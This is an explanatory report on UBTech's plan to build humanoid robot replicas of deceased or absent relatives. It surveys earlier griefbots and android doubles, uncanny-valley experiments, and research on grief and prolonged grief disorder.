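| Trait | What the daughter has | What the robot would probably have |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Her mother's height, 155 cm | The standard female body, 168 cm tall; the shortest robot at the launch was 160 cm |
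| Walk | Her own memory | No walk in a Lite or Pro; UBTech's standard movements in an Ultra |
| Hands | A few photographs | Standard hands, unless UBTech made new ones |
| Hug | Her own memory | The same reaction to pressure as any other U1 |
| Laugh | No recording | A laugh based on other people's voices |
| Private opinions | A few remarks and family stories | The language model's guesses |

Better engineering could fix some of these problems. UBTech could build a shorter body, for example, and a relative could show how the mother walked. But nobody can measure or rebuild private opinions that she never expressed.

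If the daughter asks what her mother really thought of her son-in-law, a language model can still write something warm and plausible in the mother's style. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models invent facts partly because common tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance. One of their examples is a person's birthday, which follows no pattern a model could learn, so a model that has not seen the date can only guess. A mother's unspoken opinion of her son-in-law is similar, but there is no record like a birth certificate to check the guess against.

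Engineers could instruct the replica to say "I don't know" whenever it finds no record. It would then make up fewer answers, but the daughter would often hear "I don't know" about things her mother certainly knew. Instructing the robot to keep the conversation going would make it more convincing but less truthful.

The robot's memory system, Agent Memory OS, could save an invented answer and later use it as fact. For example, a replica of a woman's mother might invent the claim that the mother always liked her daughter's husband. If the software saves that conversation, it could retrieve the remark a month later as a record of what the mother thought. To prevent this, UBTech would have to keep the mother's own words separate from what the robot says. The company has not said whether Agent Memory OS does this.

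The family could fill some gaps with their own memories, but they would have to agree on them. A daughter may remember her mother as patient, while her brother remembers her as strict. If only the daughter writes the prompt, the robot will reflect only her memories of their mother.

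## Who has tried to simulate the dead before?

People have been building talking copies of the dead since at least 2005, when the American roboticist David Hanson made a robot of the novelist Philip K. Dick. But bereaved families have mostly used copies that consist of text, sound or video on a screen. Life-size robots of particular people have mostly stayed in laboratories, universities and theatres, and some copied living people.

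### Chatbots made from text messages

On 28 November 2015, a car in Moscow hit and killed Roman Mazurenko, a Belarusian technology entrepreneur in his early thirties. His friend Eugenia Kuyda reread the thousands of messages they had exchanged since 2008, as Sisto recounts in *Chatting With the Dead*. Mazurenko had mild dyslexia and an unusual way of phrasing things. He had never been very interested in social media, so the messages were among the few traces of him she had.

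Kuyda, who ran the chatbot company Luka, spent three months gathering Mazurenko's texts for a bot that could answer as him, according to Futility Closet's *Next Best Thing* (2019). When she asked the bot how it was, it replied that it was OK but "a little down". Mazurenko's last project had been about "disrupting death", as Cool Hunting's *Symposium Stockholm 2016* (2016) notes, though that does not mean he would have wanted the bot.

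Casey Newton told the story of Mazurenko's bot in The Verge, in an article that Longreads (2016) excerpted. Mazurenko's friends wrote to the bot when they missed him, which made them feel closer to him. His mother told Newton, "There was a lot I didn't know about my child", and said that reading his thoughts on different subjects was helping her know him better.

She could learn about her son this way only if the bot repeated things he had really written. One person who tried it said the phrases were her son's, even in short answers. With a newer language model, she could not easily have told her son's opinions from what the software made up.

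In September 2020, Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer living near Toronto, used a newer model of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-3, through a website called Project December. His girlfriend, Jessica Pereira, had died of a rare liver disorder eight years earlier, aged 23, according to Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica*. Online Journalism Awards' *The Jessica Simulation* reports that the video game programmer Jason Rohrer built the site, where users could chat with ready-made characters or create their own.

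Barbeau gave the site Pereira's name and some of her real text messages. He expected little because he assumed no chatbot could reproduce her voice, Jason Fagone wrote in the San Francisco Chronicle. But the bot could improvise. When Barbeau was surprised that a ghost needed sleep, it replied that ghosts do sleep, though perhaps a little less than people.

Barbeau later described the bot as "based on her". In Nieman Storyboard's annotated version of the story, Fagone adds that the bot was also based on Barbeau. Each reply depended partly on what Barbeau had just typed, and he wanted to talk to Jessica.

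Before ending that first conversation, Barbeau told the bot, "It fulfilled something in me", and promised to come back. Fagone told Nieman Storyboard that Barbeau never again talked to it for nearly as long. Barbeau may have got most of what he needed in one night, or the later chats may have disappointed him. His case at least shows that a person can use a griefbot intensely without going on to use it every evening.

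### One meeting in virtual reality

In the autumn of 2016, Jang Ji-sung, a South Korean mother of four, lost her third child, seven-year-old Na-yeon. For a documentary called *Meeting You*, the broadcaster MBC and the company Vive Studios built a virtual Na-yeon whom Jang could meet once through a headset. MBC showed the film on 6 February 2020.

The makers describe their work in Unreal Engine's *Emotional documentary explores new compassionate possibilities of VR* (2020). It took them seven months, although Aju Daily reports eight. They based the girl's behaviour on her mother's memories and set the meeting in a park the two had visited. They recorded a child model performing the girl's movements.

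At first, the team planned to use voice recognition and AI so that the girl could react by herself. They gave this up after pilot tests, because the software could fail and they had only one chance to film. Instead, they prepared short animations and played them in order. Between animations, the figure repeated small idle movements, which the team could extend if Jang needed more time. The girl's eyes followed her mother, and she reacted when Jang stroked her hair. Special gloves let Jang feel warmth when she hugged her daughter.

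Jang had wanted to cook her daughter the seaweed soup that Koreans eat on birthdays. In the virtual park, the simulated Na-yeon enjoyed the meal, made a wish and told her mother she loved her, then turned into a white butterfly and flew away. The simulation had no voice recognition, so it could not answer questions and could say only what its makers had chosen.

In Reuters' *Mother 'reunites' with deceased daughter in virtual reality* (2020), the producer, Kim Jong-woo, says the team felt they were remembering Na-yeon rather than recreating her. Jang called the meeting a very happy time and said, "I think I've had the dream I've always wanted."

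Many other families then wrote to MBC asking to meet their own dead relatives. Kim was unsure whether MBC could make this a regular programme, because the work had been much harder than the team expected. A company selling such meetings to thousands of people would need to do far less work for each one.

### Avatars for sale

Several Chinese companies had found a cheaper way to simulate the dead by 2023. That year AFP's Matthew Walsh met Seakoo Wu at a cemetery in eastern China. Wu's only child, Xuanmo, had died of a stroke the year before at 22, while studying at Exeter University in Britain. Wu put his phone on the gravestone and played a message that Xuanmo had never recorded, in which his son's voice said he knew how much pain Wu was in.

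Wu collected photographs, videos and recordings and paid AI firms thousands of dollars to clone Xuanmo's face and voice. The results were still rudimentary, so he set up a team to build a large database about his son, hoping an avatar could one day copy how Xuanmo thought and spoke. He eventually wanted to meet a realistic copy in virtual reality and train it to recognise him as its father.

Walsh also reports that some Chinese firms said they had made thousands of "digital people" from as little as 30 seconds of sound and video. That may be enough to copy a face and a voice. But a person says only about 75 words in 30 seconds, so nearly everything such an avatar says must come from someone or something else.

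Super Brain, a company in the city of Jingjiang, offered video calls in which an employee spoke to the customer with the dead person's face and voice laid over the employee's. It also sold basic avatars, which took about 20 days to make, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800).

Super Brain also made avatars of living people, including parents who could not spend time with their children and a heartbroken woman's former boyfriend. UBTech's donated robots could similarly copy an absent parent for children who live apart from one. Super Brain's founder, Zhang Zewei, turned some people away. He told Walsh that he would not work with anyone an avatar might harm, and gave the example of a woman who had attempted suicide after her daughter died. UBTech has not described any such screening.

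By 2024, Super Brain charged $700 to $1,400 for an avatar, half as much as in December 2023, according to *Conversing With the Departed* (2024), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Super Brain and another firm, Silicon Intelligence, had together served several thousand customers. Voice and video software has improved since then, so a basic avatar probably costs less in 2026, but the two firms' current prices and customer numbers are unclear from public reporting. The cheapest U1 costs about 13 to 25 times what Super Brain charged for an avatar in 2024.

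With an iPhone app from the company 2wai, users can make a talking "HoloAvatar" themselves from about three minutes of video and add some details of the person's character, according to TechRadar's *This AI app lets you chat with the dead*. ForkLog's *AI App 2Wai for Communicating with the Deceased Faces Criticism* (2025) reports that 2wai released a test version on 11 November 2025. The former Disney Channel actor Calum Worthy and the producer Russell Geyser founded the company.

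2wai mainly invites people to copy themselves while they are alive. It promises a digital twin that "even shares the same memories", as quoted in Katie Couric Media's *Swipe To Live Forever*. The avatar can share very few memories unless the user supplies much more than three minutes of video.

Worthy's advertisement for the app shows a pregnant woman talking to an avatar of her dead mother. The avatar later reads a bedtime story, and the woman's son still consults it as an adult. Many viewers were revolted, and The Express Tribune's *AI app 2Wai lets users create interactive avatars of deceased loved ones* (2025) describes comparisons with the television series *Black Mirror*. But they were reacting to an advertisement, so their response is little evidence of how bereaved people get on with the app itself. The avatar in the advertisement remains part of the family for decades, which is closer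 to UBTech's plan than Jang's single meeting was.

### Robot doubles of real people

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, unveiled a robot copy of himself in July 2006. In *Geminoid*, Nishio, Ishiguro and Hagita explain how they built it. They moulded the silicone skin from a cast of Ishiguro, then adjusted the shape and painted the surface by hand, using photographs and MRI scans. Fifty air-powered actuators moved the body, 13 of them in the face. UBTech says the U1's head has 19 joints, which would be a modest increase over 20 years, although the two counts may not cover the same parts.

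The robot, Geminoid HI-1, could not walk and always sat. No AI of the time was good enough to hold a conversation, so an operator, often Ishiguro, spoke through the robot from another place while a motion-capture system copied his lip movements. Language models can now do much of the operator's job, which is probably the largest technical difference between HI-1 and a U1 replica.

Ishiguro found that the seated robot was like a mirror while it kept still. Once it moved, he could not recognise himself, though people who knew him well thought its movements captured him. Relatives know how someone looks when they move, so a family might instead notice where a replica's movements are wrong.

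*Representing Personal Presence with a Teleoperated Android* (Nishio, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2007) describes the first test of a robot copy of Ishiguro with one of his relatives, his ten-year-old daughter. She looked at photographs, played a word game and did simple maths with the robot and, in separate sessions, with her father. Nobody had told her that the robot was a copy of him or that he was controlling it. She found it scary, mainly because its features and movements were strange. She said it did not look like her father but couldn't say which part was wrong. She preferred her real father, partly because the robot could not play on a Nintendo Wii with her.

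A four-year-old boy who did not know Ishiguro also took part. The researchers had asked Ishiguro to keep as still as his robot, and after their first session together the boy insisted that the real man was a robot. Both children gradually got used to talking with the machine. The study had only two participants, and the girl's father was alive and would be coming home with her, but it is one of the few direct observations of a child meeting a robot double of a parent, which UBTech seems to have in mind for some of its recipients.

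BINA48, a robot that Hanson's company released in 2010, also copied a living person, Bina Aspen Rothblatt. It is a head and shoulders on a frame. Her spouse, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, commissioned it as part of an experiment by the Terasem Movement, which the couple support. Bruce Duncan, who runs the project, told Art Publika Magazine that Terasem wants to find out whether it can record enough of someone's manner, attitudes and beliefs for an AI to approximate that person, and then put the result into an avatar or robot.

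Duncan told Marketplace (2016) that Bina gave more than 80 hours of interviews, while Hanson Robotics' *Bina* puts the figure above 100. Either amount is hundreds of times what the daughter with ten minutes of voicemail would have. Bina herself could also answer follow-up questions. The robot can describe how her brother's personality changed after he came back from the Vietnam War, but repeating a story she told an interviewer is much easier than responding to something new as she would.

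Some of the publicity about BINA48 is not credible. Hanson Robotics gives it a processing speed of 48 exaflops, or 48 billion billion calculations a second. No supercomputer reached one exaflop on the standard speed test until 2022. The robot has gained a language model, according to Talking Galleries' *Bina48*, so its conversation today doesn't show what Terasem achieved with Bina's interviews alone.

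Hanson's earlier robot did copy a dead man, Philip K. Dick, who died in 1982. Hanson's team used thousands of pages of Dick's journals, letters and published writing, according to Hanson Robotics' *Philip K Dick*. The robot could see through a camera and hold conversations. Macmillan's *A Strange Machine* describes how Hanson then left its head in a sports bag on a plane on his way to San Francisco. His company built a new version with a Dutch broadcaster in 2011.

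In December 2016, a hundred years after the death of Natsume Soseki, who wrote *I Am a Cat*, Ishiguro's laboratory and Nishogakusha University in Tokyo presented a robot of him. They wanted to test whether students would learn from a robot that read his books and gave his lectures, according to Osaka University's *Android portrait of literary legend Natsume Soseki completed* (2016).

The researchers scanned Soseki's death mask, then altered the model to resemble the portrait of him at about 45 on an old 1,000-yen note, according to Makery's *I am an android* (2016). For the voice, they used recordings of his grandson, the manga critic Fusanosuke Natsume. If a family has no good recordings of the person, UBTech could similarly base the robot's voice on a living relative's. The Soseki robot, like HI-1, could not walk. In August 2018 it starred in a play by Oriza Hirata about Soseki's friendship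 with the poet Shiki, according to SHIFT (2018).

Dick and Soseki were public figures who left a great deal of writing, and their robots were made for readers and students, not for widows at home. If the Soseki robot said something false about his marriage, a scholar could correct it.

### A robot that stayed for 49 days

The Japanese artist Etsuko Ichihara designed a robot for mourners as part of her Digital Shaman Project, which she started in 2015 after her grandmother's death. The funeral had shown her how a ritual can help a family accept a death, and she wanted to create a new ritual.

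Participants give an interview while still alive, and Ichihara records their faces, voices and gestures. After a participant dies, the family puts a 3D-printed mask of the person's face on an ordinary household robot and installs a program that imitates the person's movements and speech. The program runs for 49 days, the traditional Buddhist period of mourning in Japan, according to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *Digital Shaman Project*. On the last day, the robot says goodbye and the program shuts down.

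Ichihara originally planned to use an AI chatbot. She writes in an essay for the Japanese business federation Keidanren (2022) that she changed her mind because gestures and physical presence seemed to express a person's character more strongly than conversation. The festival's description mentions "simulated conversation", but this may consist largely of messages recorded at the interview, which Ichihara has compared to leaving a will. UBTech takes nearly the opposite approach, with a very realistic body and a language model that can talk about anything.

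Ichihara told reporters in 2018 that she planned to sell the robot to the public, but she did not want a permanent version. "I think it will seriously hinder those left behind from moving on", she said, according to Global News' *Robot with 3D-printed face of deceased loved one* (2018). She said this as an artist, without trial results to support it. The project won an award at the festival, where the jury valued its concept more than its technical finish.

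Visitors to a demonstration in Tokyo were willing to approach the robots, and one who spoke to AsiaNews (2018) had lost a brother-in-law a few months earlier. Ichihara had expected an angry reaction in Japan and was surprised by how readily people accepted the idea. Most people who saw the work at exhibitions in Europe liked it too, though it often startled them. But when news stories spread around the world, some readers called it disgusting or unacceptable. Ichihara attributes the difference to a Japanese tendency to see life in objects. Another explanation is that exhibition visitors had chosen to be there and could see the robot, while most of the critics had only read about it.

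Some Japanese families have chosen dolls of the dead that do not move or speak. Takagi (2024), in *故人を模した人形における死者の見顕し*, interviewed people about two kinds of these dolls and compared them with an AI version of the late singer Hibari Misora. Takagi argues that a still doll leaves room for the family to sense the dead person in it. If this is right, each ability UBTech adds to a replica could make that harder, because a robot that answers for a dead mother leaves her daughter less to imagine.

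### How new is UBTech's plan?

UBTech calls the U1 the world's first "mass-produced" full-size, extremely lifelike robot in the headline of its launch release. In the body of the release, the company claims only that the U1 is the first "designed for mass production", and Deccan Chronicle attributes this weaker claim to it. The headline was premature, since UBTech did not start deliveries until 11 weeks later.

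Even the weaker claim is doubtful. The Russian company Promobot announced the "mass production of life-like robots that look like humans" in November 2019, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Promobot to 'mass produce' humanoid robots* (2019). Its robot, Robo-C, had artificial skin and, by the company's count, more than 600 facial expressions. Promobot also called it a world first. UBTech may still become the first to build such robots in large numbers. Promobot mentioned only "several private orders" at its launch, while UBTech expects to deliver at least 1,500 U1s in 2026.

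UBTech's replicas are not the first of their kind, and the company has not claimed they are. Promobot offered customers a robot "with any appearance" for professional or personal use. It also said it could build a language model from a particular person's favourite phrases, which UBTech has not promised. Promobot's chairman suggested Michael Jordan and William Shakespeare as possible subjects.

At a technology show in Las Vegas, Promobot co-founder Oleg Kivokurtsev said the company had refused a woman's request for a robot of her dead husband because it "wasn't ready for that". Inverse's *Promobot says this unnervingly lifelike replica of The Terminator could be yours* reports his account, but its reporter suspected the story was invented for publicity. Promobot's price was $25,000 (about 170,000 yuan), almost exactly the list price of a U1 Pro, although the model on display was only a bust.

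The release also calls the U1's language model the first "emotion-aware" one designed for long-term companionship. Whether it is the first depends on what UBTech means by "emotion-aware". Kuyda's company, Luka, had already moved from the Mazurenko bot to Replika, an app that people talk to as they would to a close friend. Millions had downloaded Replika by 2019.

UBTech's plan is new in combining features that earlier projects offered separately. Ishiguro's doubles had life-size bodies but needed an operator and stayed in laboratories or on stage. Ichihara's robot was meant for the home, but it was a standard body with a mask and stayed for only seven weeks. Super Brain and Silicon Intelligence had thousands of customers between them, but their avatars were on phones that customers could put away. A U1 replica would be life-size, talk without an operator, respond to a hug and stay in a family's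 home indefinitely. UBTech would base it on a standard product, so it could have cheaper parts and more regular software updates than a one-off robot.

Putting 100 replicas in homes would also be unusual for humanoid robots of any kind. Cheng cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that companies shipped about 18,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that less than 0.8% went to private homes. That is fewer than 144 robots, and the donated replicas alone would equal more than two-thirds of that number.

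UBTech has not said whether a family's time with a replica would have a planned end. It promises "long-term" companionship, and Cheng reports that the U1's neck locks to hold its head in position even when the power is off. If a family switched the robot off, a life-size figure of their relative would remain in the room with its head up until they covered it, moved it or gave it away.

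## Why did TechRadar call the idea "a hard no"?

The phrase comes from the headline of Lance Ulanoff's *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot* (2026), which TechRadar published on 1 July, the day after the launch. The rest of the headline says UBTech really wants to make robot replicas of loved ones and calls that "a hard no". One summary of the article calls the U1 "an imperfect combo of cool and creepy", and another says it "could eventually be configured to look like a lost loved one".

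These lines give a verdict and a feeling, but no argument. They also go a little beyond UBTech's announcement. The company plans 100 replicas, compared with more than 13,000 orders, so copying people does not look like its main aim, and it has not limited the copies to the dead. The word "eventually" is accurate, though, since no replica is known to have reached a family.

Elton Jones gave a similar but more detailed refusal in Tom's Guide's *Meet the mass-produced humanoid robot that wants to steal your face*. He thought the U1 had the "uncanny valley look" that has always bothered him in robots made to resemble people. The idea of one following him around with a loved one's face, "dead or alive", made him shudder. He was speaking only for himself, and he was interested to hear whether the robots improved their buyers' lives.

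### The debate in China

Chinese users mostly argued about other things, and none of the posts Global Times quoted mentions copying a dead relative. A woman on the social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote) wrote that she would gladly buy a U1 if it could support her emotionally, remind her to take her medicine and call the emergency services when she fell ill. She liked being able to customise its looks, but she wanted a new companion rather than a copy of someone she knew.

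On Weibo, another social network, one user welcomed the possible start of an "era of personal robots". Another asked why people might pay close to a million yuan for an "endlessly gentle and compliant" companion when they often want to leave a real relationship at the first sign of friction. The news site teiss also reports talk of "cyber boyfriends" and "cyber girlfriends". The World of Chinese's *Ultra-bionic Humanoid Robots Went Viral* describes a controversy over the prices and UBTech's ambitions for robot companionship. These posts therefore don't show that Chinese people are more willing than Western journalists to live with a replica.

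These reactions are good evidence of how each writer felt, but not of how common the feeling is, because the writers chose to speak up and Global Times chose which posts to print.

Many people were also reacting to advertising. Opinion was already divided by 9 June, when UBTech had released only two teaser videos, the first of which showed a robot from behind (The Online Citizen, *Chinese robotics company teases human-like robots with emotional AI*, 2026). *Chinese Tech Company Reveals Robot Companions For Sale* (Kenney, 2026) adds that the demonstration videos used generative AI to depict the robots and that the stage show mixed robots with human actors. Some viewers may have judged a computer-generated picture or an actor rather than a U1.

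Better evidence would come from families who had spent time with a replica of someone they knew. No such families exist yet, so experiments on humanlike faces and robots are the closest substitute.

### Mori's uncanny valley

Jones's phrase goes back to the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori. In 1970, Mori proposed that people feel more affinity for a robot as it becomes more humanlike, until it looks almost human. Affinity then drops sharply and recovers only when the robot looks fully human. On a graph, the drop forms a valley, which Mori thought movement would deepen. *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (2024) recounts that his examples of moving things at the bottom were a zombie and a motorised artificial hand.

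Later experiments have given Mori's hypothesis a good deal of support. A meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, also described in that paper, combined 72 experiments and found a large effect. *Understanding the Uncanny* tested 72 people with pictures of 60 robots and humans and found a clear valley in both their ratings and their behaviour.

The shape of the curve is less certain. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2015) describes one study in which people preferred toy robots even to humans, which would make the curve a cliff rather than a valley. In another, participants liked a very realistic android as much as a person.

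### What might cause the unease

One common explanation is that people are uncomfortable when they cannot tell whether something is a human or a machine. Another is that mismatched features, such as a lifelike face and a robotic voice, make them uncomfortable. Other researchers think that a slightly wrong face looks like a sick or dangerous person's, or that people dislike machines that seem able to feel.

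Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, turned the first two explanations into a mathematical model. It treats affinity as the opposite of surprise. Let y be how human a face looks, from 0 for a typical robot to 10 for a typical human. The affinity for a face as a member of one category is the logarithm of how probable such a face is in that category:

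A_robot(y) = ln p(y | robot)

A_human(y) = ln p(y | human)

The model then averages the two, weighted by how likely the observer thinks it is that the face belongs to each category:

A(y) = p(robot | y) × A_robot(y) + p(human | y) × A_human(y)

With the researchers' example settings, affinity is about −2.2 at y = 0, falls to −3.8 at y = 6 and rises to −1.5 at y = 10. The face at y = 6 scores lowest because it would be surprising both as a robot and as a human.

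A second version of the model adds movement, lowering affinity according to the square of the gap between how human a robot looks and how human its movements are. This is probably a problem for the U1, since people at the launch saw realistic skin combined with stiff faces and a mechanical walk.

Honda and colleagues also showed 33 adults pictures that changed in steps from a robot's face to a person's. The participants rated how familiar each face felt, a common stand-in for affinity, and their ratings dipped in the middle of the range. Blurring the pictures made the dip smaller, presumably because it hid the details that looked wrong. However, the study used pictures rather than robots, and the researchers did not recruit anyone with a strong resistance to humanoid robots, so they probably left out people like Jones.

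### Copies of familiar faces

A replica's owner knows what its face should look like, unlike the participants in most of these experiments. Diel and Lewis (2022), in *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions*, tested whether such familiarity makes errors in a face look worse. They chose five celebrities known in Britain but not in Germany, and five known in Germany but not in Britain. They made four distorted versions of each photograph by moving the eyes further apart and the mouth lower in steps.

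Thirty-three people from each country rated how eerie, creepy, strange and repulsive the faces looked. Both groups saw the same pictures, and each face was familiar to only one group.

The familiar faces seemed less uncanny than the unfamiliar ones when undistorted, but more uncanny at the largest distortion. Familiarity made no reliable difference at the three levels in between, at least when the faces were upright. In a separate task, participants were better at telling different versions of a face apart when they knew the person. Familiar faces may become creepier when distorted because people notice more of what is wrong with them.

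If this holds for robots, a very good replica would be less creepy than a standard U1, and a poor one would be creepier. By a rough estimate, the smallest distortion in the experiment would move each eye 2 to 3 mm on a life-size face, and people who knew the celebrity found it no creepier than people who didn't. So the typical error of about 1 mm in reconstructing a face from photographs might be tolerable. But a daughter knows her mother's face far better than a viewer knows a television presenter's, and a replica's movement and voice can also be wrong.

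A second experiment by Diel and Lewis, with 42 participants, found that distortions became uncanny faster in realistic faces, especially familiar ones. A rule based on realism and the amount of distortion fitted the ratings better than a valley-shaped curve. On this view, almost-human faces can seem uncanny because people are less forgiving of errors in things they know well, not because there is anything special about being almost human.

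Babies also seem to treat a near copy of a parent differently. In *Infants prefer the faces of strangers or mothers to morphed faces*, Matsuda, Okamoto and colleagues (2012) showed 51 infants, aged about 7 to 13 months, moving pictures of their mother, a stranger and an equal blend of the two. The infants looked at the blend for less time than at either original. In a control test, they looked at a blend of two strangers for about as long as at one stranger, so blending alone probably did not explain the result. The researchers could not tell whether the babies were uneasy or just uninterested.

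A later experiment somewhat supports this result. In *Combining Real‐Time Neuroimaging With Machine Learning to Study Attention to Familiar Faces*, 20 of 44 infants settled on their parent's face, 16 on a stranger's and only 8 on a blend. These blends may be somewhat like a replica made from poor photographs, which could look partly like the mother and partly like nobody in particular.

Most people who have met a robot double did not know the person it copied. Ishiguro's first double, Geminoid HI-1, sat in a museum café in Linz, Austria. In interviews, 37.5% of visitors reported an uncanny feeling and 29% said they had enjoyed talking with it, according to *Conversations with Andrea* (2025). Visitors described the robot in positive terms more often than negative ones. By contrast, Ishiguro's daughter found his double scary. One child's reaction is weak evidence, but it fits Diel and Lewis's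 finding that errors are worse in a face people know.

A replica of a living person could also be unsettling because it duplicates someone's face. In six studies reported in *The clone devaluation effect*, Yonemitsu, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) found that pictures of several people with the same face seemed eerier than pictures of people with different faces. In a follow-up with the same title, researchers scrambled the faces and found only a slight difference. This suggests that people are disturbed by seeing the same person twice rather than by repeated eyes and noses. A child whose father works in another city might feel this when the father comes home and stands next to his replica.

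### Does the unease fade?

Złotowski and colleagues tested whether people get used to a robot double. They asked 58 Japanese students to meet a robot three times and try to persuade it to give them a job. Some met Geminoid HI-2, a copy of a real man, and others met Robovie R2, which looks like a machine. The researchers gave HI-2 jerky movements and a childlike synthetic voice to make it stranger.

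Even so, both robots seemed less eerie after repeated meetings. How much the students liked a robot depended mainly on whether it was friendly, especially if it looked like a machine. *I Can See It in Your Eyes* also reports that a robot seemed less uncanny over three sessions, while eye contact with it increased.

Looking at a distorted face can also change which faces seem normal. Walton and Hills (2012), in *Face Distortion Aftereffects in Personally Familiar, Famous, and Unfamiliar Faces*, asked 48 adults to judge whether faces looked odd before and after seeing a very distorted one. The effect carried over from strangers' faces to those of the participants' own parents. A daughter who sees a replica every day might therefore stop noticing its errors. Worse, photographs of her real mother might start to look slightly wrong.

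*Ethorobotics* offers a more pessimistic hypothesis, that only massive exposure to robots in infancy could stop people from developing the uncanny response. This is compatible with the experiments on adults, which found that unease decreased but not that it disappeared.

Neither of the repeated-meeting experiments used a copy of someone the participants loved, and three meetings are very few compared with years in the same home. The first impression might even be the best one, since Złotowski and colleagues note that people can take HI-2 for a human for several seconds before they notice its imperfections. Ishiguro has worked with his doubles for 20 years and was still talking to one at a Tokyo robot show in May 2026, as Kageyama (2026) reports in *This professor asked his robot clone about the future*. But he builds them, so his situation differs from a typical relative's.

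### Is creepiness a reason to refuse?

There is some evidence that creepiness hurts sales. *The Uncanny Valley in medical simulation-based training* (2025) summarises four experiments in which people found more humanlike consumer robots warmer but thought less of them because they were uncanny. The experimenters advised companies not to make robots too human. UBTech, by contrast, has given the U1 visible pores, blood vessels and fingerprints.

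Yet UBTech does not need most people to like the U1. Thousands of customers put down deposits, though these were refundable, and a car dealer may want a robot that makes people stare. Guizzo argues in *Who's Afraid of the Uncanny Valley?* that designers should not be afraid to explore the valley, and some will have to if anyone is to build a convincing android. Sales are also a poor test of the donated replicas, because the families will not pay for them.

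It is harder to say whether creepiness is a moral reason against replicas. In a 1997 essay against human cloning, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that repugnance can express wisdom that people cannot put into words, though he accepted that revulsion is not an argument. Someone who shares TechRadar's verdict could say that people recoil from a moving copy of a dead parent because something is wrong with it, even if they cannot explain what.

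The experiments make this defence less convincing. Diel and Lewis could make a face creepy just by moving its eyes apart, which wrongs nobody. Mori's artificial hand is an even better example, since its owner has no reason to stop wearing it just because some people may find it eerie.

A widow might find her husband's replica comforting while her grandson is too frightened to enter the room. Jones can refuse to have such a robot near him, but the grandson may have no choice. Such unease is a good reason for UBTech to let everyone in a household meet a replica before living with it, and to take it back if they cannot bear it, but a much weaker reason to stop other families from having one.

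Other objections would apply even if nobody found the robot creepy. Marr (2026), in *Would You Bring A Dead Loved One Back As An AI Robot?*, worries that replicas could interfere with grief, copy people without their consent and give deepfakes a physical body. Better engineering would not answer these concerns, and it might make the problem of grief worse, because a more convincing copy could be harder to give up.

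## Would a replica help or harm a grieving or lonely person?

No published study has followed anyone living with a replica robot. The closest evidence comes from theories of grief, interviews with griefbot users, and trials of family recordings, companion robots and chatbots. It suggests that many people would find a replica comforting at first, but gives little idea of how they would be doing after a year.

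### What theories of grief predict

For much of the 20th century, many psychologists followed Sigmund Freud in thinking that mourners had to detach themselves from the dead. In *Continuing Bonds* (1996), Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued instead that many people keep a lasting inner tie to someone who has died, and that this can be a normal part of grieving. A widow might still ask herself what her husband would have advised, or talk to his photograph. *How do People Use Social Media to Maintain Continuing Bonds in Bereavement?* describes how people now keep up such bonds online.

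If continuing bonds are normal, wanting a replica is not in itself a sign that something is wrong. But some bonds may help more than others. In a 2010 survey, Nigel Field and Charles Filanosky separated internal bonds, such as treating the dead person as a role model, from external ones, such as briefly seeing or hearing them. People with strong internal bonds tended to report more personal growth. External bonds were more common among people who had lost someone violently or felt responsible for the death.

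The survey cannot show that external bonds harmed anyone, and they may sometimes help. *The impact of after-death communications on grief and meaning-making among the bereaved* (2026), a review of research on people who felt they had had contact with the dead, concludes that these experiences can help mourners find meaning and manage their emotions. A replica would give mourners something to see, hear and touch. It seems more likely to help a daughter if it prompts her own memories than if she comes to need it in the room to feel close to her mother.

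Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's 1999 dual process model divides a mourner's difficulties into two groups. Some come from the loss itself, such as missing the person and going over the death. Others come from the life that follows, such as living alone, learning to handle the money or meeting new people. In this model, people cope by alternating between the two and taking breaks from both.

The model implies that a replica would help most if its owner could use it for a while and then put it aside. It could do harm by keeping the owner's attention on the loss, or by letting them avoid the changes that follow. For example, a widow whose husband always did the family's tax return could ask the replica for help and hear the answer in his voice. She would finish the form, but might put off finding out that she can manage without him. A life-size figure of him in the room would also make it harder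 for her to take a rest from grief.

### Prolonged grief disorder

Most people's grief eases over time without treatment. Grief that stays intense and disabling is diagnosed as *prolonged grief disorder*. The two main diagnostic manuals define it slightly differently. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 requires persistent longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them, together with intense emotional pain, for at least six months.

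Under the American manual, DSM-5-TR, an adult can't receive the diagnosis until at least 12 months after the death. The longing or preoccupation must have occurred nearly every day for the past month, along with at least three of eight other symptoms. These include disbelief about the death, numbness, avoiding reminders of it and feeling that life has no meaning. In both manuals, the grief must disrupt the person's life and exceed what their culture would expect.

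Most estimates of how many bereaved adults have the disorder fall between 3% and 10%, according to *When the body speaks of loss*. The rate seems to depend heavily on how the person died. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026) puts it at about 9.8% after natural deaths and 49% after unnatural ones, such as accidents, suicides and killings. It also describes parents who have lost an only child as particularly vulnerable.

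These percentages are rough. In *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, Treml, Linde and colleagues (2024) found that prevalence among 1,071 bereaved Germans depended on the criteria they applied. In *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, Eisma (2026) criticises a recent review of deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic for including studies that used older definitions of the disorder, which differ a good deal from the current ones.

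Even so, the figures matter for UBTech's plan because Cheng's list of recipients includes bereaved parents and martyrs' families. Among 100 bereaved recipients, the estimates above imply about 10 with the disorder if every death was natural, and 49 if every death was unnatural. The real number could be well outside this range, since some families may have lost someone decades ago. But some recipients would probably already be ill when they received a replica.

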